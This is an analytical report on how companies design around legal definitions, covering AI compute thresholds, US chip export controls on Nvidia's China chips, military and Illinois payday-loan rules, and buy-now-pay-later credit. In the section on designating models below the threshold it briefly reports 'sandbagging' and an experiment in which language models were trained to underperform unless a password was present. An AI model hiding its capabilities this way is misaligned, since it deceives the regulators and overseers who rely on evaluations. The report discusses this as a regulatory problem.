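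If the teacher writes all 15 trillion tokens, generating them takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the student over the threshold. So the recital limits the use of distillation to avoid the threshold to some extent. But it doesn't mention the 6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the teacher, though much of the student's ability comes from that training. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, addressed this by also covering a model distilled from a covered model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

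A developer can also use computation when the model answers instead of during training. A model that writes 50 solutions to a math problem and submits the most common answer will usually do better than the same model answering once. The 49 extra attempts don't count toward the training total, but any reinforcement learning used to teach the model to reason at length does.

The third way is algorithmic progress. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-modeling performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then exempt new models as capable as those that seemed dangerous when the legislature set it.

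The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and it performed about as well as GPT-4o. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. A newer model can also take less computation to train than the one it replaces. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because additional training of a smaller model improved performance more for the computation used. Epoch expected the next generation to need more computation again.

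None of this is evidence of a design-around. Smaller models are cheaper to train and faster to run, so developers would want them even without the thresholds. If developers were stopping early to escape the EU's rules, an unusual number of models would probably have training totals just below the threshold, such as 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and few would be just above it. Stopping 5% short reduces performance very little, but this helps only a developer that was already close to the threshold. One that planned a run of 10²⁶ operations would have to cut it by nine tenths.

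Yew and colleagues also describe a tactic that would leave no such trace. A developer could spread training over many separate devices, some outside its control, and then claim it didn't know the total compute.

### Designating a model below the line

A powerful model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations poses the same problem for a regulator whether its developer was avoiding the law or was just efficient, but a rule against circumvention applies only to the first case. A residual clause in Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers both. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers factors including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The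 student model in the example could therefore be well under the threshold and still be subject to the full set of duties.

A provider whose model exceeds the training-compute threshold can argue that the model doesn't in fact pose systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation.

A developer could try to influence a designation by making its model look less capable. Yew and colleagues mention "benchmark shopping", in which a developer publishes only the tests on which its model does poorly, and "sandbagging", in which the model deliberately underperforms. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to score badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password. Volkswagen's software similarly lowered a car's emissions during inspections. Hiding a model's abilities would also hurt business more than stopping a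 training run early, because the company would have to hide them from customers who read the same benchmarks as regulators.

Designating a model takes longer than applying a threshold, because officials have to find the model, evaluate it and defend their decision. California's SB 53 gives officials no equivalent power. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Until the legislature acts, a developer whose models have all stayed below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under SB 53, however capable those models are.

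## Export controls on AI chips

Compute thresholds in AI laws are based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, whereas US export controls are based on measurements of the chips that do this arithmetic. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, has required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time it reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The bureau wanted to keep China from using the chips for weapons, surveillance and military AI. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, responded to both the 2022 and 2023 definitions with chips that fell just outside them.

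### The 2022 rule and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it had two features. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, and it had to have a performance score of at least 4,800:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Multiplying speed by the number of bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in any manual or brochure, but ignored any speed gained by skipping zeros.

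Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800. The retailer Viperatech's product page, *NVIDIA A800 Enterprise 80GB PCIe*, lists the same 312 trillion operations but links of only 400 GB/s. The chip's connection to the rest of the computer adds 64 GB/s, for a total of 464. The A800 therefore had the same score as the A100, but its slower links put it outside the rule.

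Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, according to Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia also said production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, before the bureau published the rule on October 7. The company already knew roughly what the rule would cover. In August it had disclosed a government letter requiring licenses for the A100, the newer H100 and any future chip that matched the A100 in both performance and chip-to-chip speed.

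Reducing the A100's performance by 4% would also have taken it outside the definition. But the H100 scores about 15,800, so Nvidia would have had to cut its performance by 70% to get below 4,800. Slowing the links weakened the chip much less. The version for China, the H800, kept the H100's score but had links of 400 GB/s instead of 900.

The bureau may have included the link condition to exempt harmless gaming chips, some of which reach 4,800 but have no fast links. The condition also made the definition easier to avoid.

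### What the slower links cost

Developers train a large model on many chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so slower links make them spend more time waiting. Viperatech notes that a system can hold only eight A800s, compared with 16 A100s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* repeats a Chinese report that the A800 runs at 70% of the A100's speed. That figure may refer to the links, since the A800's 400 GB/s is 67% of the A100's 600 GB/s, or to a task that depends heavily on them. It can't refer to peak arithmetic speed, which is the same for both chips.

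DeepSeek provided better evidence in its December 2024 technical report on V3, which it trained on 2,048 H800s. The main training stage took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Training took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second. The older, restricted A100 has a theoretical maximum of 312 trillion at 16 bits, the precision that most developers then used for training. The H800, which Nvidia could sell freely, therefore exceeded that maximum in actual use.

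DeepSeek's engineers had to compensate for the slower links. They sent the data for each token to at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines, and had the chips calculate while data was in transit. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processors on each chip to handle communication. The export rule probably accounts for only part of that 15% share, because a cluster of H100s also has to move data between machines.

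The 54 days cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including some H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The US had also banned the H800 by then, so his remark is better evidence of harm from a chip shortage than from slow links between chips.

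The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reached a similar view of the links well before V3. When it revised the rule in October 2023, it wrote that it had learned some chips outside the first definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### Performance density and the H20

The revision removed the link condition. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses because of their scores alone. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explained that a new measure, performance density, was meant to "preempt future workarounds":

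density = score ÷ chip area in square millimeters

Without the density limit, Nvidia could have sold smaller chips for customers to combine. Two equal halves of an A100 would each have scored 2,496, well below the limit of 4,800, but they would have kept the A100's density of about 6.0, which is above the new density limit of 5.92.

| Score | Density | What an exporter to China had to do |
|---|---|---|
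| 4,800 or more | any | get a license |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | get a license |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days |

These are the requirements for data-center chips. A chip that fits any row is covered, so a designer has to avoid all four. Nvidia did so with the H20, which uses the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. The score is 1.3% too low for the third row and the density is about 9% too low for the fourth, so Nvidia could sell the chip without a license or even a notification.

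Nvidia needed a large chip to keep the density low. With the same score, a chip of 700 square millimeters would have had a density of 3.4, and Nvidia would have had to notify the bureau. Part of the cost of avoiding that requirement was therefore making a large chip and leaving much of it unused.

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the new chips were "perfectly straddling the line". On November 9, just over three weeks (23 days) after the bureau announced the revision, they reported that Nvidia already had samples.

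| Chip | Score | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 1,935 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 1,935 | 6.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | 19 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | 19 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2.9 |

The bureau had stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 GB/s link speed as the H100. The bureau had never used memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, and the H20's was higher than the H100's.

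AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, made a less powerful version of its MI300 for China, but TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H800* reports that it was still too powerful to get an export license.

The 2023 rule also exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300. Nvidia released a version for China with 11% fewer processing cores, which lowered its score to about 4,700. Nvidia said this version was about 5% slower in games.

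### Training and running models on an H20

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, so it is a poor chip for training. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H20s with the same efficiency, the main stage would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. Finishing in 54 days would have required roughly 13,700 H20s, and chips and electricity would have cost correspondingly more. A large company could do this, but the 2023 rule made training more expensive in a way that the link limit had not.

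Running a trained model is different because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 can therefore write about 19% faster, close to the advantage of over 20% that Patel and colleagues reported. The advantage shrinks when a chip answers many users at once, because the chip can then use each reading of the parameters for several replies, and its speed at arithmetic becomes the limit.

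The harm from the H20 therefore depends on what China uses it for. Since late 2024, developers have improved models by letting them reason at length before they answer, and by having them generate many attempts at a problem during training. Both methods require generating a lot of text, the task the H20 is best suited to. The bureau's 2023 definition measured training ability fairly well, but training ability was becoming a smaller part of a chip's value.

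### The April 2025 letter

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia, officials cited the risk that Chinese supercomputers would use the chips. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

The government could do this without rewriting the definition. A provision of the 2022 rule lets the bureau tell an individual company that a product needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that it will end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The provision works much like a residual clause and, unlike the density limit, did not require officials to predict the next design.

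Nvidia prepared another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which used slower graphics memory. Avoiding the controls now required a much larger sacrifice in performance, because the chip lacked the fast memory that had made the H20 attractive. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop buying the new chip. By then the US government had reversed its position on the H20 and agreed to license it in return for 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese government discouraged purchases of that chip too.

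### The 2026 limits

On January 15, 2026, the bureau replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. The final rule in the Federal Register (2026) applies this policy to chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800 and has bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, qualifies. So does AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900.

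A chip that reaches either limit loses the easier review, so a designer can't compensate for slow arithmetic with fast memory, as Nvidia did in the H20. Two other conditions prevent a special version for China from qualifying. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and shipments to China may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to US customers, which is zero for a chip that Nvidia sells only in China.

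The bureau also stopped relying on brochures. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

These conditions are harder to design around, but they come with a much more permissive policy. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's score and no restriction on its links. Chinese buyers with a license could get a better chip than any Nvidia had designed to avoid the earlier definitions.

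Few Chinese companies have received the H200. Washington approved sales to ten of them, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing has restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Earlier in November, around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why. American reluctance is an unlikely explanation, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the department's export bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

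### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without importing it by renting time in a data center abroad. In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule against this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

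About 760 H100s reach that total. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would score about 32 million, well above it. The rule counts data centers together if they are networked to work as a unit, so a Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of several operators would exceed the limit if it linked them this way. It could probably still use separate sites to run a finished model, since different sites can answer different users, but training one model across them would need the kind of connection that makes the rule count them together.

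The control applies only to chips that meet the bureau's definition of an advanced chip. A foreign data center full of H20s therefore appears to fall outside it, even though a Chinese company could use those chips to run its models.

### Whether the weaker chips were avoidance

Nvidia's description of the 2022 limits as a "clear test" is fair. The bureau published two numerical limits, and Nvidia built a chip that stayed below one of them. The bureau also wrote that it had taken a "calibrated approach" and had tried not to interfere unduly with trade. If officials wanted China to have slower chips while American companies kept the revenue, a degraded chip was what they wanted. Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia also have less reason to support domestic competitors such as Huawei.

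Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, supported both readings in December 2023. She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. Later that month she said Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, though not the most powerful ones.

The case for calling the chips compliant is weak for the A800 and H800 but stronger for the H20. The bureau found that chips outside its first definition were nearly as good for training, and DeepSeek's results with the H800 support that finding. The H20 has 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100. Nvidia had therefore made much of the reduction the bureau wanted if the aim was to slow the training of large models, but not if it was to limit China's use of advanced AI.

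### Why the bureau could act quickly

The bureau replaced its 2022 definition in about a year, while Congress still hasn't changed the autodialer definition that the Supreme Court interpreted in 2021. One reason the bureau could act faster is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it issue a rule without first publishing a proposal, inviting comments or delaying the rule's effective date. The Act also exempts these decisions from the usual federal provisions for court review of agency action. The bureau didn't ask for public comments on the 2022 rule until it issued the rule. It received 43 relevant comments, and its revision adopted some of their suggestions and rejected others.

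The subject also helped, because only a few companies make such chips, their performance is measurable, and the bureau has technical advisory committees drawn from industry. A legislature that wants to change its definition of a companion chatbot has to assemble a majority again, and may then have to defend the new wording against a free-speech challenge.

A year was still long enough for Chinese companies to buy large numbers of chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that China's biggest internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth from Nvidia, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. The bureau was much slower to deal with remote access. It asked for comments on cloud computing in October 2023 and issued its rule three years later.

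The bureau's power to change definitions quickly also makes the law less predictable. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later, under a new administration, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026. The rule on remote access took effect on the day it was published. Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the new limit allows have 90 days to get a license, and Morrison Foerster warns that the bureau has made contestable claims about whether some of the data centers' earlier arrangements were legal.

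## Short-term loans and buy now, pay later

The US Department of Defense took eight years to rewrite its definition of which loans to soldiers had capped rates, even though a lender could escape the cap by making a loan one day longer than the definition covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its first definition of an advanced chip after about a year. Both agencies could change these definitions without going back to Congress.

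In 2006, Congress passed the Military Lending Act, which caps the annual percentage rate (APR) on consumer credit for active-duty service members and their dependents at 36%, including most fees. The Department of Defense had to define "consumer credit". Its main concerns were payday loans, which are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, and title loans, which are secured by the borrower's car. A borrower who can't repay in full on the due date often pays a fee to renew the loan, and can keep paying fees without reducing the debt.

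### The 2007 definition

The Department of Defense's *Limitations on Terms of Consumer Credit Extended to Service Members and Dependents* (2007) covered a payday loan only if it met all of these conditions:

- it was closed-end credit, meaning a fixed loan and not a line of credit that the borrower can draw on repeatedly
- its term was 91 days or less
- the amount financed was $2,000 or less
- the borrower gave the lender a check to hold or permission to debit a bank account.

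The rule covered a title loan only if it was closed-end and lasted 181 days or less. It also covered closed-end loans that borrowers repaid from their tax refunds, whatever their length or size.

The limits in payday loan definitions were well above the usual loan's length and size. Where states set limits, they allowed 46 days and $519 on average. But such a wide margin deters lenders from leaving the definition only if exceeding the limits is expensive. A lender that stretches a two-week loan to 92 days at the same rate collects interest for longer, so it could even profit from leaving the definition if defaults didn't rise too much.

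Many commenters on the draft warned that lenders could "change one aspect of their product to evade the regulation". The department still kept the conjunctive test, because it feared that a broad definition would make lenders withdraw useful installment loans and because the federal banking agencies had asked for "clear lines". It promised to watch the market and revise the rule if necessary.

### Longer, larger and open-ended loans

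In December 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2014), published an example of each way around the rule:

| Condition the loan did not meet | Loan | APR |
|---|---|---|
| title loan of 181 days or less | $2,575 for 12 months, to a service member's spouse in Illinois | 300% |
| payday loan of $2,000 or less | $2,600 for a year, from a California company | 219% |
| closed-end credit | line of credit from an offshore internet lender to a service member in Delaware | 584% |

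The spouse in Illinois paid $5,720 in charges. At 36%, with equal monthly payments, she would have paid about $530.

The Department of Defense's *Enhancement of Protections on Consumer Credit for Members of the Armed Forces* (2014) cites a survey of 19 online payday lenders, in which 12 offered loans above $2,000 and 17 offered terms longer than 91 days. About 54% of service members were stationed in states where they could get a payday or title loan that the rule didn't cover. In the department's own survey, 11% of enlisted members said they had used payday loans, title loans, pawnshops, bank deposit advances or installment loans at rates above 36%. The true share is probably higher, because service members also underreported other borrowing that embarrassed them. Only 8% said they had taken help from military relief societies, but the societies' records suggest 12%.

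Deposit advances were short loans that banks made against a customer's next paycheck. The rule did not cover advances that banks set up as lines of credit. In the CFPB's sample, 22% of service members' accounts took at least one advance in a year, compared with 16% of accounts overall. Service members borrowed more than $50 million this way and paid about $5 million in fees, typically at APRs above 300%.

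Lenders designed some of these loans for reasons other than escaping the federal rule. The Center for Responsible Lending (2008) had pointed out that title lenders in Virginia and Kansas used lines of credit to avoid state consumer protections, so their loans were already outside the new federal definition. An online lender with mostly civilian customers had little reason to redesign its loans for soldiers. The survey figures show how much high-cost lending fell outside the definition, but not how much of it lenders had changed because of the definition.

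The longer loans may also have been less harmful in one respect, since borrowers are less likely to need a renewal when they don't owe the whole sum at once. According to the Department of Defense, bank regulators and consumer advocates look for four things in a good small loan: an APR of no more than 36%, a term of at least 90 days, repayment in installments and a check that the borrower can afford it. A one-year installment loan meets the second and third conditions. However, a borrower who pays a 300% APR for a year still pays more than twice the amount of the loan in charges.

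Five years after the first rule, the Consumer Federation of America (2012) urged the department to study the rule's effects, noting that the group hadn't been able to survey service members itself. The department produced its 2014 report after Congress asked for one.

### The 2015 rule

In *Limitations on Terms of Consumer Credit Extended to Service Members and Dependents* (2015), the Department of Defense conceded that a payday lender could avoid the cap by changing the loan's length, size or closed-end form. The new rule covers credit for personal, family or household purposes if it carries a finance charge (broadly, any charge for the credit) or is payable by written agreement in more than four installments.

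Because either feature is enough to bring a loan under the Act, a lender can avoid the Act only by giving up both its charges and long repayment schedules. A payday lender earns its money from the charges, so giving them up would end its business. Lenders also can't easily hide interest in other fees, because the cap counts application fees, credit insurance and most other charges. The Act itself exempts mortgages and loans to buy a car or other personal property that secures the loan.

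Banks and credit unions asked for an exemption, but the final rule has no general one. Finance companies argued that the rule would cut off installment loans that military families needed and that the relief societies couldn't replace. The main payday lenders' association supported covering more products, saying this would make protections more consistent. Its members' payday loans were already subject to the cap, unlike competing products.

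The department expected lenders to spend about $106 million on compliance in the first year and $30 million each year after that. It estimated that service members would save $100 million to $119 million a year in charges.

Lenders had to comply from October 2016, or October 2017 for credit cards. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Military Lending Act and the Effects of High Interest* (2021), several online lenders that had charged service members rates of up to 700% began offering loans of $500 or more at up to 35.95%. Others stopped lending to the military. The department had no indication that service members lacked access to credit they needed, and its counselors saw fewer people in trouble with high-cost loans.

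Critics cite a less favorable Urban Institute study of credit-bureau records for borrowers with low credit scores. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New study finds Military Lending Act expansion had limited impact* (2023) reports that the wider rule did not improve these borrowers' credit or debt outcomes. *Do-Nothing Policies Can Do Harm*, by the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, quotes the study as finding "suggestive evidence" that people with the lowest scores had less access to credit. But the study was about revolving credit such as credit cards. Payday lenders usually don't report to the main credit bureaus, so these records can't show how much borrowers saved by avoiding payday loans.

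The research on the 2007 rule is also mixed. *Tough Times Borrowing* (Galperin and Mauricio, 2015) found no long-term effect on service members' credit standing. The Cato Institute's *Wrong Kicks Route 36* cites a 2017 study that found no significant benefit, and another that found payday loans helped military families buy food before payday. But the Department of Defense cites research by Scott Carrell and Jonathan Zinman, who found that airmen with access to payday loans performed worse at work and were less likely to stay in the Air Force. Borrowers could still get high-cost loans in a slightly different form under the 2007 rule, so a weak effect from the rule would not show that such loans were harmless.

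### Illinois changes the number of days

Payday lending in Illinois is a clearer case of designing around a definition. In 2001 the state restricted loans of up to 30 days, and lenders began offering 31-day loans. The Payday Loan Reform Act of 2005 then limited charges and renewals on payday loans, which it defined as lasting no more than 120 days. Lenders moved to loans longer than 120 days, which fell under an installment-loan law with no rate cap. The new length had no obvious purpose except to avoid the Act.

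The legislature regulated these longer loans from 2011 but still allowed high rates. Before the next reform, installment payday loans cost an average of 228% a year and ordinary payday loans 297%, according to *Illinois’s Predatory Loan Prevention Act* by the Woodstock Institute, which campaigns for the state's current rate cap.

That cap came in March 2021 with the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, which limits rates on nearly all non-bank consumer loans to 36%. Financial Services Perspectives' *Illinois Caps Consumer Loans at 36% Rate, Limiting Consumers’ Access to Credit* (2021) explains that the Act covers closed-end loans, lines of credit and retail installment sales. A lender that exceeds the cap can be fined up to $10,000 per violation, and the loan is void. Lenders can no longer avoid the limit by adding a day to a loan, because the cap applies to loans of any length.

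Banks are exempt, so a lender's best remaining option is to work with one. Federal law lets a bank charge customers in other states the rates its home state allows. A finance company can find the borrowers, have a bank in a state without a rate cap make the loans, and buy most of the right to repayment. The Act's anti-evasion clause treats the finance company as the lender if it has the predominant economic interest in the loan. The clause also forbids disguising a loan as another transaction, such as a sale and leaseback of the borrower's property.

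This clause is harder to apply than a limit on days, because an official has to see the contracts between the company and the bank. The Woodstock Institute, an advocacy group, alleges in *Illinois's Predatory Loan Prevention Act* (2026) that there are "strong indications" that OppFi, a Chicago lender, is violating it. This allegation is not a court finding.

Pawnbrokers kept a much higher limit. The Woodstock Institute lists a maximum of 240% for pawn loans after the reform.

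### What happened to Illinois borrowers

The same fact sheet reports that consumers paid $607 million in interest and fees on payday, title and small consumer loans in 2019 and almost nothing on these loans in 2022. The institute calls the difference a saving. But some borrowers took out other loans instead, and others may have paid late fees on their bills, so the net saving was probably smaller.

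*Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the supply of credit. It compares Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, which all adopted 36% caps on non-bank lenders between 2016 and 2022, with seven states that had no such caps. Lending to the riskiest borrowers fell sharply. *Interest Rate Caps Shift Credit Access, the Fed Finds* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that the number of credit accounts held by subprime borrowers, who have low credit scores, fell by 20% relative to the other states. AFSA's *NY Fed* (2025) quotes the finding that the riskiest borrowers were unable to get cheaper loans from banks and credit unions instead.

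According to Nawrocki, credit moved between borrowers more than it shrank overall. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, uses a simple model to explain why high-risk borrowers lose credit. If lenders need to charge such a borrower 80% to cover expected defaults and costs, a 36% cap makes them lend her less or turn her away.

Rate caps especially affect small loans because much of the cost of making a loan doesn't depend on its size. Suppose a lender spends $60 to process a one-year loan. At a 36% annual rate with equal monthly payments, a $250 loan brings in about $51 in charges and a $2,000 loan about $411. The lender loses money on the smaller loan even if every borrower repays. A cap can therefore lead lenders to offer larger loans, which leaves some people with either no loan or more debt than they wanted.

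Losing access to an expensive loan may hurt someone who needs $300 to fix the car she drives to work, but it may help someone who would have renewed the loan for six months. A fall in lending therefore doesn't by itself show whether borrowers are better or worse off.

In the Online Lenders Alliance's *An Illinois Consumer Survey* (2023), most former users of short-term loans said they had struggled with bills since the cap, and some reported skipping vital expenses or pawning valuables. The alliance represents lenders and surveyed people who had relied on their loans. The Woodstock Institute's *The Predatory Loan Prevention Act is Working* cites a poll in which more than three quarters of respondents said they had met their need for cash without cutting essential spending. Neither result shows how the same people would have fared without the cap, and the institute acknowledges that no comparable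 data exist from before the Act.

The Congressional Research Service's *Short-Term, Small-Dollar Lending* describes a February 2026 Senate bill that would extend the Military Lending Act's protections, including its 36% cap on annual rates, to all consumers.

### Why the law counts installments

The Department of Defense took its 2015 test from the federal Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to tell customers what credit costs. The Act was aimed at credit with a finance charge, so a seller could avoid it by dropping the separate charge and raising the price of the goods. For example, a store that sold a $100 radio for twelve payments of $10 could claim that the price was $120 and the credit was free.

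The Federal Reserve Board therefore wrote the regulations to also cover credit payable in more than four installments, even if the seller claimed to charge nothing for it. Leila Mourning, a 73-year-old widow in Florida, agreed to buy magazine subscriptions from a door-to-door salesman for $3.95 at once and $3.95 a month for 30 months. The contract did not state the total, which was $122.45. When she stopped paying, the company demanded the full balance, and she relied on the Board's rule to sue over the missing disclosures.

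The company said it had charged her nothing for credit. An appeals court held that the board had gone beyond the Act by covering sellers who might not impose any finance charge. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Mourning v. Family Publications Service* (1973), holding that the board could cover some transactions without a finance charge to stop sellers from hiding one, because Congress had authorized the board to prevent evasion. Congress added the four-installment test to the Act in 1974.

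The number of installments is a proxy feature. Asking for a fifth payment doesn't harm a customer, but a seller that waits a long time for its money is more likely to have included the cost of waiting in the price. Credit is covered if it meets either this test or the finance-charge test, so a seller can't escape the definition just by moving the finance charge into the price, which would cost it almost nothing. The definition still doesn't cover credit that has no finance charge and that customers repay in four installments or fewer.

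### How pay-in-four works

Suppose a customer buys a $200 coat through a buy now, pay later lender such as Afterpay or Klarna. She pays $50 at the checkout and three more installments of $50 at two-week intervals, with no interest. The lender pays the store the full price at once, minus a fee.

If that fee is 4%, the lender gets $8 for advancing $150 that the customer repays over six weeks. If the $8 were interest on the outstanding balance, the annual rate would be about 69%. This comparison overstates the cost of the credit, because the fee also covers processing, fraud losses and acquiring new customers, and the store would have paid a fee on a card purchase too. But stores have to recover the fee, and if they raise prices to do it, customers who pay in cash help cover it too. This resembles the hidden charge that worried the Federal Reserve Board, except that a separate lender now collects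 the money.

A late fee doesn't normally bring the loan under the Act, because charges for unexpected late payment don't count as finance charges. The installment test applies to each agreement separately. A customer with five such loans has 20 payments to track, but none of the loans exceeds the limit.

Pay-in-four appears to fall outside the American rule, but it doesn't seem to have been invented for that purpose. Afterpay used four payments in Australia before it entered the US market in 2018, and that number had no special status in Australian law. American lenders still have a legal reason to keep four payments, the largest number the test allows. They also offer longer loans, many with interest, for which they must make the Act's disclosures. The rule probably affects how they divide their products.

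The Military Lending Act uses the same test, so an interest-free pay-in-four loan to a soldier is usually outside that law too. The Department of Defense noted the rise of these loans in 2021 and estimated that about 20% of millennials used them.

### Benefits and harm

In a 2022 market report, the CFPB found that five large lenders made 180 million pay-in-four loans worth $24.2 billion in 2021, up from 16.8 million loans worth $2 billion in 2019. A later CFPB study found that about a fifth of consumers with a credit record used such a loan in 2022.

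For a customer who pays on time, the loan costs less than carrying the same purchase on a credit card at 20% interest. Borrowers default on only about 2% of these loans, according to the CFPB's later study, although more than half of the loans go to people with subprime credit scores. But lenders usually collect automatically from a debit card, so a borrower can repay the loan and then lack the money for another bill. *Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later*, by deHaan and colleagues, found that new users went on to incur more overdraft charges, credit card interest and late fees than similar non-users.

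The CFPB found that 63% of buy now, pay later borrowers had more than one of these loans at once at some point in the year, and 33% borrowed from more than one lender. Many of the loans did not appear on credit reports, so one lender often couldn't see what a customer owed another. In the Federal Reserve's survey for 2024, 24% of users said they had paid late, up from 18% a year earlier.

The harm per loan is still much smaller than in the military cases, where the spouse paid $5,720 to borrow $2,575. A buy now, pay later customer might pay a $7 late fee on a $200 coat. Disclosing an APR of 0% would do little for that customer. She would benefit more from a lender that checked her other debts, or from a right to stop paying if the coat never arrived.

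### The CFPB's reading of "credit card"

In May 2024 the CFPB tried to give customers some of those rights without changing the installment test. Some of the Act's duties apply to all credit card issuers, even if the credit has no finance charge and is repayable in four installments or fewer. The agency issued an interpretive rule that treated an online account as a credit card if a customer could use it repeatedly to borrow for purchases. Lenders with such accounts would have had to investigate disputes, credit refunds and send billing statements.

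A lender that made customers submit a new application for each purchase could have argued that it had no account of the kind the rule covered, but this would have removed some of the convenience that attracts customers. In October 2024 a financial technology trade group sued the CFPB, arguing that the agency had imposed new duties without following the required procedure. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the rule before any court had decided whether an account can count as a card.

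### New York and the United Kingdom

New York enacted a licensing law for buy now, pay later lenders the same month. It covers closed-end credit for a consumer's particular purchase, with or without a finance charge and regardless of the number of payments, so a lender can't avoid it by offering three installments instead of four. Lenders need a license from the state's Department of Financial Services and must follow rules on disclosures, refunds and disputes. Those duties begin 180 days after the department issues its regulations.

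British law had a wider exemption than American law. The exemption covered interest-free credit for a purchase if the customer repaid it within 12 months in no more than 12 payments. Lawmakers meant to spare ordinary arrangements, such as paying a gym or a dentist in installments, but buy now, pay later lenders went on to build a large business within it. Klarna let British customers pay in three installments, well below the limit, which suggests that it did not choose that number to escape the law.

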